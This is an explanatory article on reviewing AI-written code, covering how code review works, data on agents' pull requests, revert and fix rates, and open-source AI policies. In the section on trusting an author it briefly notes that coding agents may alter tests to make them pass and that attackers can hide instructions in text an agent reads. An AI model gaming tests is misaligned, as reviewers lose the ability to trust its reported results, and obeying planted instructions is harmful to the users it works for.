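# Should AI-written code be reviewed like a stranger's work or a colleague's?

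## How code review works and who counts as the author of AI-written code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. Most professional software teams require it, as do most large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. How closely the reviewer looks has always depended partly on who wrote the change. A maintainer (someone authorized to accept changes into an open-source project) may read a newcomer's first contribution line by line but only glance at a small fix from a long-standing member.

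AI systems now write a large share of new code, and neither "stranger" nor "colleague" describes them well. They often have a colleague's access to the codebase, but nobody can discipline them, and a model's good record may not carry over to its next version. People disagree about whether to review AI-written code like an outsider's work, a colleague's, or that of an insider with limited authority, or to base review only on the risk of the change.

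### From pull request to merge

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes whenever it opens an empty file. A developer makes a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and fixes the fault there. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the project. The pull request shows every line added or removed and describes the purpose of the change. Automated checks, which are tests and scans, run immediately on every proposed change. If one fails, the developer usually fixes the problem before anyone else spends time on it.

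A reviewer then reads the change, leaves questions beside particular lines, and either approves it or requests edits. The developer responds with more commits (saved sets of edits), the checks run again, and this repeats until someone approves the pull request or closes it. The last step is to merge the change into the project's main code.

Many projects have a merge gate, a set of conditions that a change must meet before it can be merged, usually an approval and passing tests. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, administrators set these conditions through "branch protection" rules, which can also limit who may merge. Chung and Hassan (2026) note in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that administrators can bypass the rules unless the rules explicitly apply to them too, and that side branches may accept changes with no review.

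A coding agent can take the developer's place in almost all of this. It is an AI system that edits a codebase, runs tests and opens pull requests with little step-by-step direction. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reproduces a typical case from GitHub. The agent GitHub Copilot received a problem report, wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. After a human reviewer commented, Copilot made another commit to address the comment and posted a reply.

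The most familiar purpose of code review is to find faults that automated checks missed. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, whereas a reader may notice that a fix for empty files also discards the user's unsaved work. Review also spreads knowledge, because at least two people then understand the change. It assigns responsibility too, because the approval puts a second name beside the author's. AI authorship affects these last two purposes more than fault-finding, since the reviewer may be the only person who has read the code and the only human named on it.

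Everyday code review falls well short of the ideal, even when people wrote the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on modern review as finding brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals. Any fair comparison has to judge the review of AI-written code against this ordinary light reading, since few human authors get a meticulous inspection.

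### What it means to trust an author

"I trust this author" can mean that the author is competent, means well, or that someone will take responsibility if the change goes wrong. All three are usually true of a long-standing colleague, so teams rarely need to distinguish between them.

Reviewers know their colleagues' competence in some detail, including who is careful with databases but careless with dates. They don't know a stranger's competence, although the pull request offers some clues. There may be far more evidence about an AI system than about any single person, since thousands of teams use the same model, but that evidence covers only one version of the model and the kinds of task people have given it. The usual clues are also less useful for AI-written code. Tidy code with a clear description suggests that a human author took trouble over it, but a language model can produce both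 with almost no effort.

Reviewers can most easily presume good intentions in a colleague, whom the employer has interviewed and who has a salary and a reputation to lose. Most strangers who offer a fix want to help, but the project cannot easily identify the few who want to plant a weakness. A coding agent has no grudge and takes no bribes, but its training may have left it with habits that nobody wanted, such as altering a test to make it pass, and an attacker can hide instructions in text that the agent reads. It is awkward to say that software "means well", so the practical question is whether the agent will keep to what its user asked for, even where nobody checks.

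An AI system is less answerable for its code than either a colleague or a stranger. A colleague can explain an odd line a year later, get up at night to fix it, and lose a job over it. A stranger can disappear, but loses the account and any reputation attached to it. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but it may have no memory of writing the code, and no penalty means anything to it, so someone else has to answer for the code.

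It may be unclear who is answerable for AI-written code. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular pull request, from accountability, the responsibility for the code once it is in the project. A team can be accountable for code that no person clearly endorsed, for instance when repository rules allow a change to merge automatically after the tests pass. A reviewer may therefore have reason to trust an AI system as much as a colleague to write competent code, but less than a stranger to answer for it. Using a single level of trust for both would misjudge at least one.

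### With help, under a sponsor, or alone

AI-written code comes from several kinds of tools. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) sorts them by how much work the developer hands over. Autocomplete tools suggest the next few words or lines. AI assistants generate whole functions or files on request. Agents take on a complete feature or problem report, then plan, write, test and submit the change themselves.

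A programmer who uses autocomplete, and usually one who uses an AI assistant, is still writing the code, with AI help. The programmer chooses what to keep and can explain it to the reviewer, and so is the author in the ordinary sense.

When an agent writes the code, the person who directs it or submits the result is the human sponsor, who answers for the contribution without having written it. Sponsors differ in how much they know about what they submit. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects have adopted agents, describes a range from a developer who approves each of the agent's actions to an agent that picks up a bug report and submits a complete pull request. A sponsor who read and tested every line can vouch for the code almost as a colleague would, while one who forwarded it unread cannot, yet the pull request may look the same in both cases.

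An agent can also submit a change that no one specifically asked for. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) contrasts Copilot and Devin on this point. Copilot starts work when a maintainer assigns it a problem report, so the change has a human sponsor even though the pull request comes from a bot account. Devin, which people use through a web page or the chat program Slack, can explore a codebase and choose its own tasks.

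The name on the account is therefore a poor guide to authorship, which complicates the research. Chung and Hassan traced 29,585 pull requests involving five AI tools and treated whoever made the first commit as the initiator. By that measure, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests from Copilot, Cursor and Devin, while humans started at least 95.6% of those from OpenAI's tools and Anthropic's Claude Code. But a change written entirely by OpenAI's agent counts as human-initiated if the commit carries the user's name. The difference between the tools may therefore depend as much on whose name each product puts on its commits as on who directed the work.

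People performed nearly all of the merges. Automated accounts performed 54, or 0.24%, and a person had reviewed the change beforehand in 33 of those cases. The other 21 had no recorded review, but they may still have followed rules that a person set up. The logs record which account performed a merge but not who decided on it.

### How much code AI writes

Estimates of the AI share of new code vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The largest count comes from GitHub's annual report. Coding agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026, which was more than 40% of all pull requests on the platform that month, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

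The share of agent-written work visible from outside GitHub is smaller. The research site Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of them, as of December 1, 2026. Much of the gap is probably because Amplifying can count only public work on which the agent left a mark, while GitHub can use its own records. *Agentic Much?* counts projects instead of pull requests, and puts adoption of coding agents at between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026.

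The share is higher inside the AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in its stock-listing documents that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's summary of the filing, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. This increase matters more for review than the 90% share, because an engineer who used to read 200 lines of a colleague's code a day would have to read 9,000 at the same ratio.

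Writing code is a narrower task than directing the work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, describes a similar division of labor, in which AI is automating some components of AI research and development but humans remain involved, and the work from end to end has not sped up significantly. Where people still direct the work, the code has a sponsor in the sense used above, however closely that person reads it.

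The figures are less certain outside these companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's April figure, which covers code that engineers approved, alongside a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That estimate combines code written with AI help and code an agent wrote outright, so it can't be compared directly with Google's figure.

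### The AIDev dataset

Much of what researchers know about the review of AI-written code is based on one dataset, AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan assembled at Queen's University in Canada. The first edition contained 456,535 pull requests by agents, up to June 22, 2025. The current edition extends to August 1, 2025 and contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (a repository stores a project's code).

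Most studies use a curated subset, which contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Stars are GitHub users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. For these pull requests, Li and colleagues supply the comments, the reviewers' verdicts, the edits and a timeline of events. An automated classifier labeled each pull request by purpose. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that 43% added features, 24% fixed bugs and 12% changed documentation.

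Li and colleagues found the agents' work by searching GitHub for the marks that each product leaves. The table gives the marks they used for the first edition and the number of pull requests in the current curated part.

| Agent | Identifying mark | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name beginning "codex/" | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name beginning "copilot/", plus a check of the account name | 4,970 |
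| Devin | Devin's own bot account | 4,827 |
| Cursor | Branch name beginning "cursor/" | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 459 |

This method misses any AI-written change whose author removed the mark or never had one, so AIDev over-represents openly AI-written work. It can also count AI work as human. Duma and colleagues inspected AIDev's sample of 6,618 human pull requests and removed 1,044, nearly one in six, because automated agents had created them. Studies that skip this step compare agents' work with a supposedly human sample that includes some of it.

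The human sample also came without detailed commit data, which *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) had to retrieve separately. The review tables cover only the agents' pull requests, as Kraishan (2026) points out in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, so anyone comparing reviews of human and AI work must collect the human reviews themselves.

The data also lack details about the reviews themselves. Chung and Hassan found no information on branch protection, so a merge without review could mean that the team was careless or that the project never required review. They also had to drop 42% of Copilot's pull requests, largely because many timelines stop after 30 events. Those with the busiest discussions were the most likely to be dropped. The event log also doesn't show how long a reviewer spent reading the code before approving it.

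AIDev also includes only public code, so it leaves out the private codebases of companies such as Anthropic and Google, where engineers know one another and managers can impose rules.

The most serious limit of the AIDev data is its age. The records stop in the summer of 2025, before any of today's models existed, and the mix of products has since changed. Codex accounts for almost two thirds of the curated part and Claude Code for little more than 1%. From May 2026 onward, by Amplifying's count, Claude Code averaged about 90,500 marked public pull requests per weekday, against an estimated 28,200 for Codex. Researchers still use the older data. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), from October, drew its sample of 465 pull requests from AIDev. Results about the quality of the agents' code are probably the most outdated. Results about how people treat contributions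 labeled as AI may hold up better, since reviewers' habits change more slowly than the models do, but nobody can confirm that from these records.

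## The case for reviewing AI-written code like a stranger's

Long before AI wrote code, open-source projects developed customs for safely accepting code from strangers. Supporters of treating AI-written code like a stranger's want reviewers to apply those customs to it. They argue that an AI system has no standing in the project, so its code should not get the trust that regular members have earned.

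### How projects treat unknown contributors

A newcomer usually starts with a small change. Many projects label suitable problems "good first issue". These are seldom urgent and exist mainly to help someone learn the codebase. The newcomer gives a reason for the change and answers the reviewer's questions. Larger changes normally need agreement first. At Ghostty, a terminal program, each pull request should address a problem or feature that the maintainers have already accepted, and they may close or ignore one that nobody discussed beforehand. The rules are stricter for proposals to change the programming language Zig. Under Zig's *Code of Conduct*, an outsider must persuade a core team member to file the proposal and argue for it.

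An outsider has no right to a review, even for good work. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation admits that good pull requests have sometimes waited a long time because the core team cannot keep up.

Permission to merge comes last. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, describe the usual path as an onion, in which people move inward from passive user to active user, then start sending patches, and eventually become core developers. Few get that far. Casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but only 1.73% of the commits, according to earlier research by Pinto and colleagues that Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*

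Maintainers accept those odds because a few newcomers go on to contribute work worth many times the effort of coaching them. Cro calls this "contributor poker", since the maintainer bets on the person and not on the first pull request. A maintainer could often write the change faster than they could coach a newcomer through it. Most of the benefit of reviewing a stranger's code comes later, once the newcomer knows the codebase and the core team trusts their judgment.

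### When effort stops signaling good faith

Even a mediocre patch used to take hours and some knowledge of the project, so few people sent one without caring about the result. Maintainers at LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, would often review any change, because sending one suggested that the author might stay with the project. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues could once tell from the mistakes in a patch what had confused its author, but finds that AI now hides those gaps in understanding.

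Generating a plausible patch now takes minutes, but reading it takes about as long as before. Suppose a contributor spends three hours writing a fix by hand, a reviewer spends half an hour on it, and the project accepts half of these fixes. Then suppose a contributor can generate a fix in five minutes, reviewing it still takes half an hour, and only one in twenty is good enough.

| | Written by hand | Generated |
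|---|---|---|
| Sender's minutes per attempt | 180 | 5 |
| Reviewer's minutes per attempt | 30 | 30 |
| Share accepted | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| Sender's minutes per accepted fix | 360 | 100 |
| Reviewer's minutes per accepted fix | 60 | 600 |

These invented numbers show how the sender's and reviewer's incentives can differ. An accepted fix now takes the sender less than a third as much time as before, even though 19 attempts in 20 fail, but it takes the reviewer ten times as much. If the reviewer could recognize each bad fix in three minutes, finding the good one would take 87 minutes instead of 600, which is why letting maintainers close a pull request after a glance is appealing.

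The LLVM project's "golden rule" is that a change should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. LLVM calls a submission that doesn't meet this standard an "extractive contribution".

Curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, came close to the one-in-twenty case. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15% of the reports had described real vulnerabilities for years, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. The team therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's submissions were obvious "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made material, and he suspected that AI had misled the people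 who wrote many of the others.

curl may be an unusual case, however. Report volumes at comparable programs that also paid rewards, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed mostly flat over the same period. Nor had curl seen the same problem in its pull requests.

Across open source as a whole, the measured change in pull requests is much milder. Afroz and colleagues studied more than 1.2 million pull requests to 294 popular projects between 2023 and 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, then compared its projection for 2025 with what happened. The projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than expected, an increase of 6.8%, while the share that maintainers merged was only about 1% lower. The researchers could not see who had used AI, so other changes in 2025 could have contributed. The paper's title compares AI slop to a denial-of-service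 attack, in which a flood of requests knocks a website offline. The average changes look more like those of a busier year, though some projects fared far worse.

### What projects have written down

Projects have only recently begun to set rules for AI contributions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub and found 118 with an AI policy. In September, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 2,000 repositories plus 36 well-known projects and organizations and found a total of 281 policies.

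| | 118 policies | 281 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allow AI help with code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Discourage it (first study) or forbid it (second) | 22% | 14.9% |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% (a high level) |

The studies used different categories, and the second included hand-picked projects, so the figures do not prove that attitudes softened. They do contradict the impression that open source is increasingly rejecting AI. Only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, about 12%, had a policy on AI that the researchers could find.

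Most of the conditions resemble the old rules for newcomers. High involvement means the submitter must review, understand or test the change, or be able to answer questions about it. In 43.4% of the policies, the submitter is explicitly responsible for the result. Only three of the 281 policies accept low involvement. Twice as many policies forbid AI in conversation with maintainers (27.8%) as permit it (13.9%), though many of the projects that forbid it welcome AI-written code. This makes sense if maintainers use the conversation to check whether the submitter understands the change.

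Software projects often treat an agent acting alone worse than a human stranger. Zed, a code editor, refuses all contributions from autonomous agents. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instruct any such agent that reads their guidelines to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, are more lenient. They label a suspect pull request "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds.

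These rules are still changing. Of 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of them.

### A ban, a duty to explain and a guarded door

Zig's *Code of Conduct* has one of the strictest bans, covering AI-generated code and prose as well as AI help with translation, spelling, brainstorming and finding bugs. Cro explains the ban as part of contributor poker. Most AI-based submissions had been poor, including pull requests that would not compile and a first contribution of 10,000 lines. Cro accepts that someone could use AI and still be a valuable contributor. But the team has more applicants than it can coach, so it sees no reason to bet on the riskier group.

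This reasoning depends on having a surplus of willing people, which many smaller projects lack. The ban can also keep useful code out of the project. Willison (2026) reports that the developers of Bun, a JavaScript tool written in Zig and owned by Anthropic, made Bun compile four times faster using a private version of Zig. They said they did not plan to offer the change to the main Zig project because of the ban. One Zig core contributor gave separate reasons for not accepting the change, so the ban may have done less harm in this case than it first appears.

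LLVM lets contributors use any tool but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read all generated code and text before asking anyone else to look at it, label substantial AI content and be able to answer questions during review. An agent may not post code or comments without human approval. When a submission seems to break the policy, a maintainer can paste in a standard reply asking the author to justify the review time. The project adopted the policy after AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The webpack project's *AI Usage Policy* contains almost the same wording, and LLVM borrowed some of its text from a proposal by the Linux distribution Fedora.

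One of LLVM's examples of a good AI-assisted contribution is a pull request that includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimization preserves a program's meaning. A reviewer can rely on such a proof without knowing who wrote the code or how much effort went into it. Few kinds of change come with evidence that strong, but when one does, it matters much less that effort no longer works as a signal.

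Ghostty controls who may submit code. A first-time contributor opens a discussion, describes the proposed change briefly and in their own words, and waits for a maintainer to vouch for them. Software closes any pull request from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. Even people who had contributed before the system began must apply. Ghostty's maintainers don't object to AI-written code, and they suggest that contributors question an agent until they understand every effect of the change. But contributors must then be able to explain the change without AI. Repeat offenders go on a public list that other projects can use to block them too.

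curl tried removing the incentive. It stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026 but continued to accept them from anyone. It moved them to GitHub, found the system there inadequate, and returned to the reporting platform HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains. The flood shrank at first. Then a different one arrived. By April most reports involved AI and their quality was high, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, although only one of that week's seven described a confirmed vulnerability. In a later post, *The pressure*, Stenberg reported more than one submission a day, twice the 2025 rate, and was spending nearly every working day on them.

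This second wave of reports shows a limit of the outsider view. Strict intake saves time when most submissions are worthless, but it helps much less when they are detailed and often correct, because rejecting them would leave real faults in the software. Better AI reduced the waste at curl but did not lighten the workload of the people who had to read the reports.

### Rules that maintainers cannot enforce

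Disclosure rules depend on contributors' honesty. Some people told Zig's team that they had not used a language model, then revealed that they had by repeating a chatbot's mistakes in the follow-up discussion. The JavaScript project Deno rejects pull requests on suspicion alone of undisclosed AI use, which risks punishing honest authors whose prose sounds mechanical. Because careless contributors have the most reason to hide their AI use, a disclosure rule may mainly bring extra scrutiny to careful ones.

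Honest contributors may not know what to disclose, either. The developers of the game engine Godot presume that changes of fewer than 15 lines are trivial, while other projects ask about "significant" or "meaningful" AI use without defining it. The maintainers of the Python library Requests require contributors to delete the tags that name an AI tool as co-author. The AIDev researchers used those tags, among other marks, to find agents' work, so rules like this keep some AI-written code out of the research record. The developers of the database ClickHouse see no need for disclosure, since they regard AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard.

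Cro replies that people who say violations of Zig's ban can't be detected miss its purpose, which is to help the team choose whom to invest in. A rule can influence who tries to contribute even if it doesn't catch everyone who breaks it. But Zig's team recognized hidden AI use by its errors, and better models make fewer errors.

A more robust approach is to apply the same rules to every newcomer, whether or not AI wrote the code. Under Ghostty's vouching system, a maintainer must approve contributors before they can submit code. LLVM requires contributors to answer questions whether or not their code is labeled as AI-written. Likewise, the 239 reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection.

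A contributor's written explanation is weak evidence that they understand the code. Afroz and colleagues propose asking contributors what alternatives they considered and why the project needs the change, because they think such understanding is hard to fake over a long exchange. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly agents will learn to pass such tests. A current model can already give a fluent account of code it has just written, and a sponsor can paste that account into the discussion. Requiring written answers may still deter people who want quick credit. A live conversation would be better evidence of understanding, but it would take even more of the maintainer's time.

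### What strict intake costs newcomers

Barriers against careless AI use also hinder beginners, whose first attempts can look much the same. The clearest warning sign is the low share of pull requests merged from people who submitted just once to a project. Afroz and colleagues estimate that in 2025 maintainers merged roughly 41% of these, where earlier trends predicted about 50%, a relative shortfall of 18.18%. For people who contributed more than once, the relative shortfall was only 3.45%.

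The estimate does not show why the share fell. One-time contributors may have sent worse code, in which case maintainers were right to reject more of it. Or maintainers may have grown less patient with unfamiliar contributors and rejected work they would once have helped to improve. Probably both happened, but only the second would be a drawback of strict intake.

In the same data, one-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all the rest came from people who had contributed more than once, a group that includes long-standing members and paid staff. This complicates the outsider view, because stricter screening of strangers would hardly have affected the increase, at least in these 294 projects.

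A project that turns away casual contributors loses little code in the short run because they make few commits. The loss comes years later, when the project needs new maintainers and has trained none. Rejection can discourage people permanently. Rahman and colleagues summarize research by Steinmacher and colleagues in which about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience had demotivated or discouraged them.

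Maintainers under pressure tend to prefer defenses that take little of their time. When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would probably adopt, 73% chose stricter automated checks, 71% chose closing submissions with obvious warning signs without reading them, and 67% chose making contributors show that they understand their work. Only 39% favored requiring verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member, which is roughly Ghostty's system. The least popular option, at 34%, was bringing in more people to sort submissions, the only one of these measures that would add reviewer time.

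Some projects try to protect beginners directly. LLVM forbids AI on its "good first issues", since an automated fix saves the project little and uses up a chance for someone to learn. Ghostty's maintainers offer to help junior developers who want to improve, provided they work without AI. Both measures help people who want to learn to program without AI, but they offer less to a beginner who has only ever programmed with it.

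### A stranger who never becomes a regular

The old customs assumed that maintainers would get to know new contributors over time. Long participation gave maintainers a reason to spend an hour explaining a mistake, because the contributor might not repeat it, though it never guaranteed good intentions, as the xz backdoor showed in 2024. An agent may begin its next task with no memory of the review. Its sponsor may learn nothing either if they just paste the reviewer's comments into a chatbot. One mentor in the study by Afroz and colleagues asked whether maintainers were now "supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini".

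Projects can supply some of the memory that coding agents lack by writing instruction files for them. Hora and colleagues found such files in 775 of the 2,000 repositories they examined. A maintainer who keeps correcting the same error can add a line to the file, and agents that load it will receive the instruction in later tasks. These files work better for rules that someone can put into words, such as which tests to run, than for the judgment a regular contributor develops over years. They also don't make the agent responsible for code that fails after the merge.

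If an agent always counts as a stranger, its thousandth change would need the same full newcomer's review as its first. That might be manageable for a project that receives a few such changes a month, but if agents write most of a team's code, the reviews would use up the time the agents were supposed to save. LLVM has made one exception to its policy. After a formal proposal, it approved a bot to maintain a particular set of build files.

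In practice, trust depends on the person submitting the code. Ghostty's *AI POLICY* applies only to outside contributions. The project's maintainers may use AI as they see fit because they have "proven themselves trustworthy to apply good judgment". A stranger's code can therefore be refused under rules that don't apply to a maintainer using the same model.

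## The case for reviewing it like a colleague's

Like Ghostty's maintainers, most people who submit code inside a company know the codebase and will probably still be there when something breaks. Supporters of the colleague view argue that when one of these people has an AI write a change, it is still a colleague's work and should get the same review as any other change from that team.

### What an AI shares with the team

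A coding agent inside a team lacks some of a stranger's disadvantages. It can search the whole codebase, run the same tests as everyone else and load the team's instruction files. The employee who directs it is also responsible for the result. On this view, that employee is the author for every purpose that matters to the team, and the AI is a tool they used.

In the Discourse post *AI Can Code (But It Doesn’t Care About Quality)*, a tech lead at the forum-software company writes that contributors must understand their pull requests and stand by them, as many open-source policies also require. Reviewers should hold AI-written code to the same standard as human-written code and should not accept "the AI wrote it" as an excuse.

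If agents lacked knowledge of the project, reviewers would have to keep pointing them to existing code elsewhere in it. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for such reminders on pull requests opened between December 2024 and September 2026. Of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named an existing file, function or similar item outside the change. Human pull requests in many of the same repositories showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference specific to agents. Many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of developers who often worked on the project, so those developers may have supplied some of the missing knowledge, as the colleague view expects.

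The practical argument for reviewing AI-written code like a colleague's is that it saves reviewers' time. If the code is as sound as a teammate's, reading it twice as carefully finds few extra faults and leaves less time for changes that need closer review. The argument depends on the code being that sound, which researchers have tested mainly by tracking changes after the merge.

### What happened after the merge

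Kraishan used the AIDev data to compare 33,596 pull requests by agents with 4,027 by people. Of these, 26,283 had merged and had complete records for the next 90 days, and Kraishan counted how many were later reverted. A revert undoes a merged change and is a rough sign that the change was faulty.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Odds of a revert relative to people's changes (95% interval) |
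|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| People | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Only Codex and Devin have rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. Claude Code's rate is based on just 267 merged pull requests, so its true rate could be well above or below the human one.

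The gap between Codex and Devin is wider than the gap between either of them and people. The agents' pooled rate would be about 7.7%, which looks better than the human rate only because Codex wrote three quarters of the merged changes. A team that uses Devin learns little from that average. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used an automatic code checker on Python samples and found a similar spread among language models. The human-written samples contained more defects in total than ChatGPT's but fewer than Qwen's.

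Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Much of the difference came from passwords and similar credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. A pattern search cannot show whether an attacker could exploit the code, and it misses flaws that depend on context.

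The share of pull requests with at least one warning sign also varied by product, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. But Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, so each one was far more likely to contain a warning sign somewhere. Per line of code, the difference from people was negligible.

Evidence from inside a company is closer to the situation the colleague view describes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. It analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Over that time, the share that the company labeled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. If AI-written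 code had been much worse than the engineers' own, such a large shift should have raised both rates.

This is probably the best evidence for the colleague view, though it allows other explanations. By the end, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests and approvals without comment had become more common, so people may have noticed fewer of the faults. Automated reviewers had also taken over much of the checking and may have caught problems that would otherwise have raised the rates. Even at a flat rate, engineers who merge twice as many changes will have about twice as many reverts and fixes.

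### Lower acceptance, often without a reason

AI-written changes are less likely to be merged. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same 157 projects. Projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Since the same people submitted both sets, the gap can't come from AI users being weaker programmers or less well known to the projects.

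The gap may still have little to do with the code. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, 59 (64.1%) had no explanation. Only four were recorded as rejected for a technical shortcoming, and one sponsor withdrew a change because of doubts about Claude's output. In other cases the team had chosen another solution, or the developer had opened the pull request only to run the automated checks. Among accepted changes, similar shares were merged without revision, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code and 58.5% of those made without it.

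Acceptance is a weak measure of quality for human authors too. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained statistical models to predict whether a project would accept a pull request. The models used only information visible when the request was opened, such as the length of the description, the size of the change and the popularity of the project, and did not analyze what the code did. The best scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. High scores are easier to reach when projects accept most of what they receive, but presentation and circumstances seem to account for much of whether a request is accepted.

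### Why few reverts need not mean few faults

Nobody assigned tasks to people and agents at random. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' most common tasks were documentation, dependency updates and tests. A human colleague who mainly did that kind of work would probably have few reverts too.

In Kraishan's study, only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests came from the same projects as the human ones. Much of the comparison, especially for Codex, is therefore between different projects, whose teams may differ in when they undo a change.

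Counting reverts also misses most kinds of escaped defect (faults that get through review), because developers often repair faulty code without undoing the change that introduced it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a case in the hysteria2 project where Copilot introduced code that could have let an attacker run commands on the machine. A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed the risk. A search for reverts would not have found this defect. Kraishan's method could also overcount, since it looked for revert-style messages on later commits to the same file, and some of those commits may have undone a different change.

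*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) was designed to avoid these problems, and its results on similar data were less favorable to agents. It counted merged pull requests that had a specific fault repaired by a later one, with each match confirmed by human annotators and an AI judge. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged changes had needed such a fix, against 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of confirmed fixes in this one, at 5.5%. Its users may have preferred repairing code to reverting it.

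Whether a gap of this size justifies a double standard depends on how much harm a fault does. The raw rates imply about one extra fix for every 75 merged changes. If stricter review took an extra 15 minutes per change and prevented all of those extra fixes, reviewers would spend nearly 19 hours for each fix avoided.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, used newer records, from May 2025 to May 2026, to track when later commits changed or deleted individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects. Overall, this happened to AI-written and human-written lines at similar rates, and the difference in reverts could have been chance. But bug fixes changed AI-written lines at a 51% higher rate. Six months after the merge, they had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. An automatic security scanner also reported serious problems 1.51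 times as often per line in the agents' commits, which makes Kraishan's pattern search less reassuring.

In the same study, later commits changed AI-written lines relatively more often in projects that merged more code without review. Each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges went with an increase of about 6%. Projects that skip review may have other problems, so this doesn't prove that the lack of review caused the increase. But it fits the colleague view, which assumes that the code gets an ordinary review, though many projects don't provide one.

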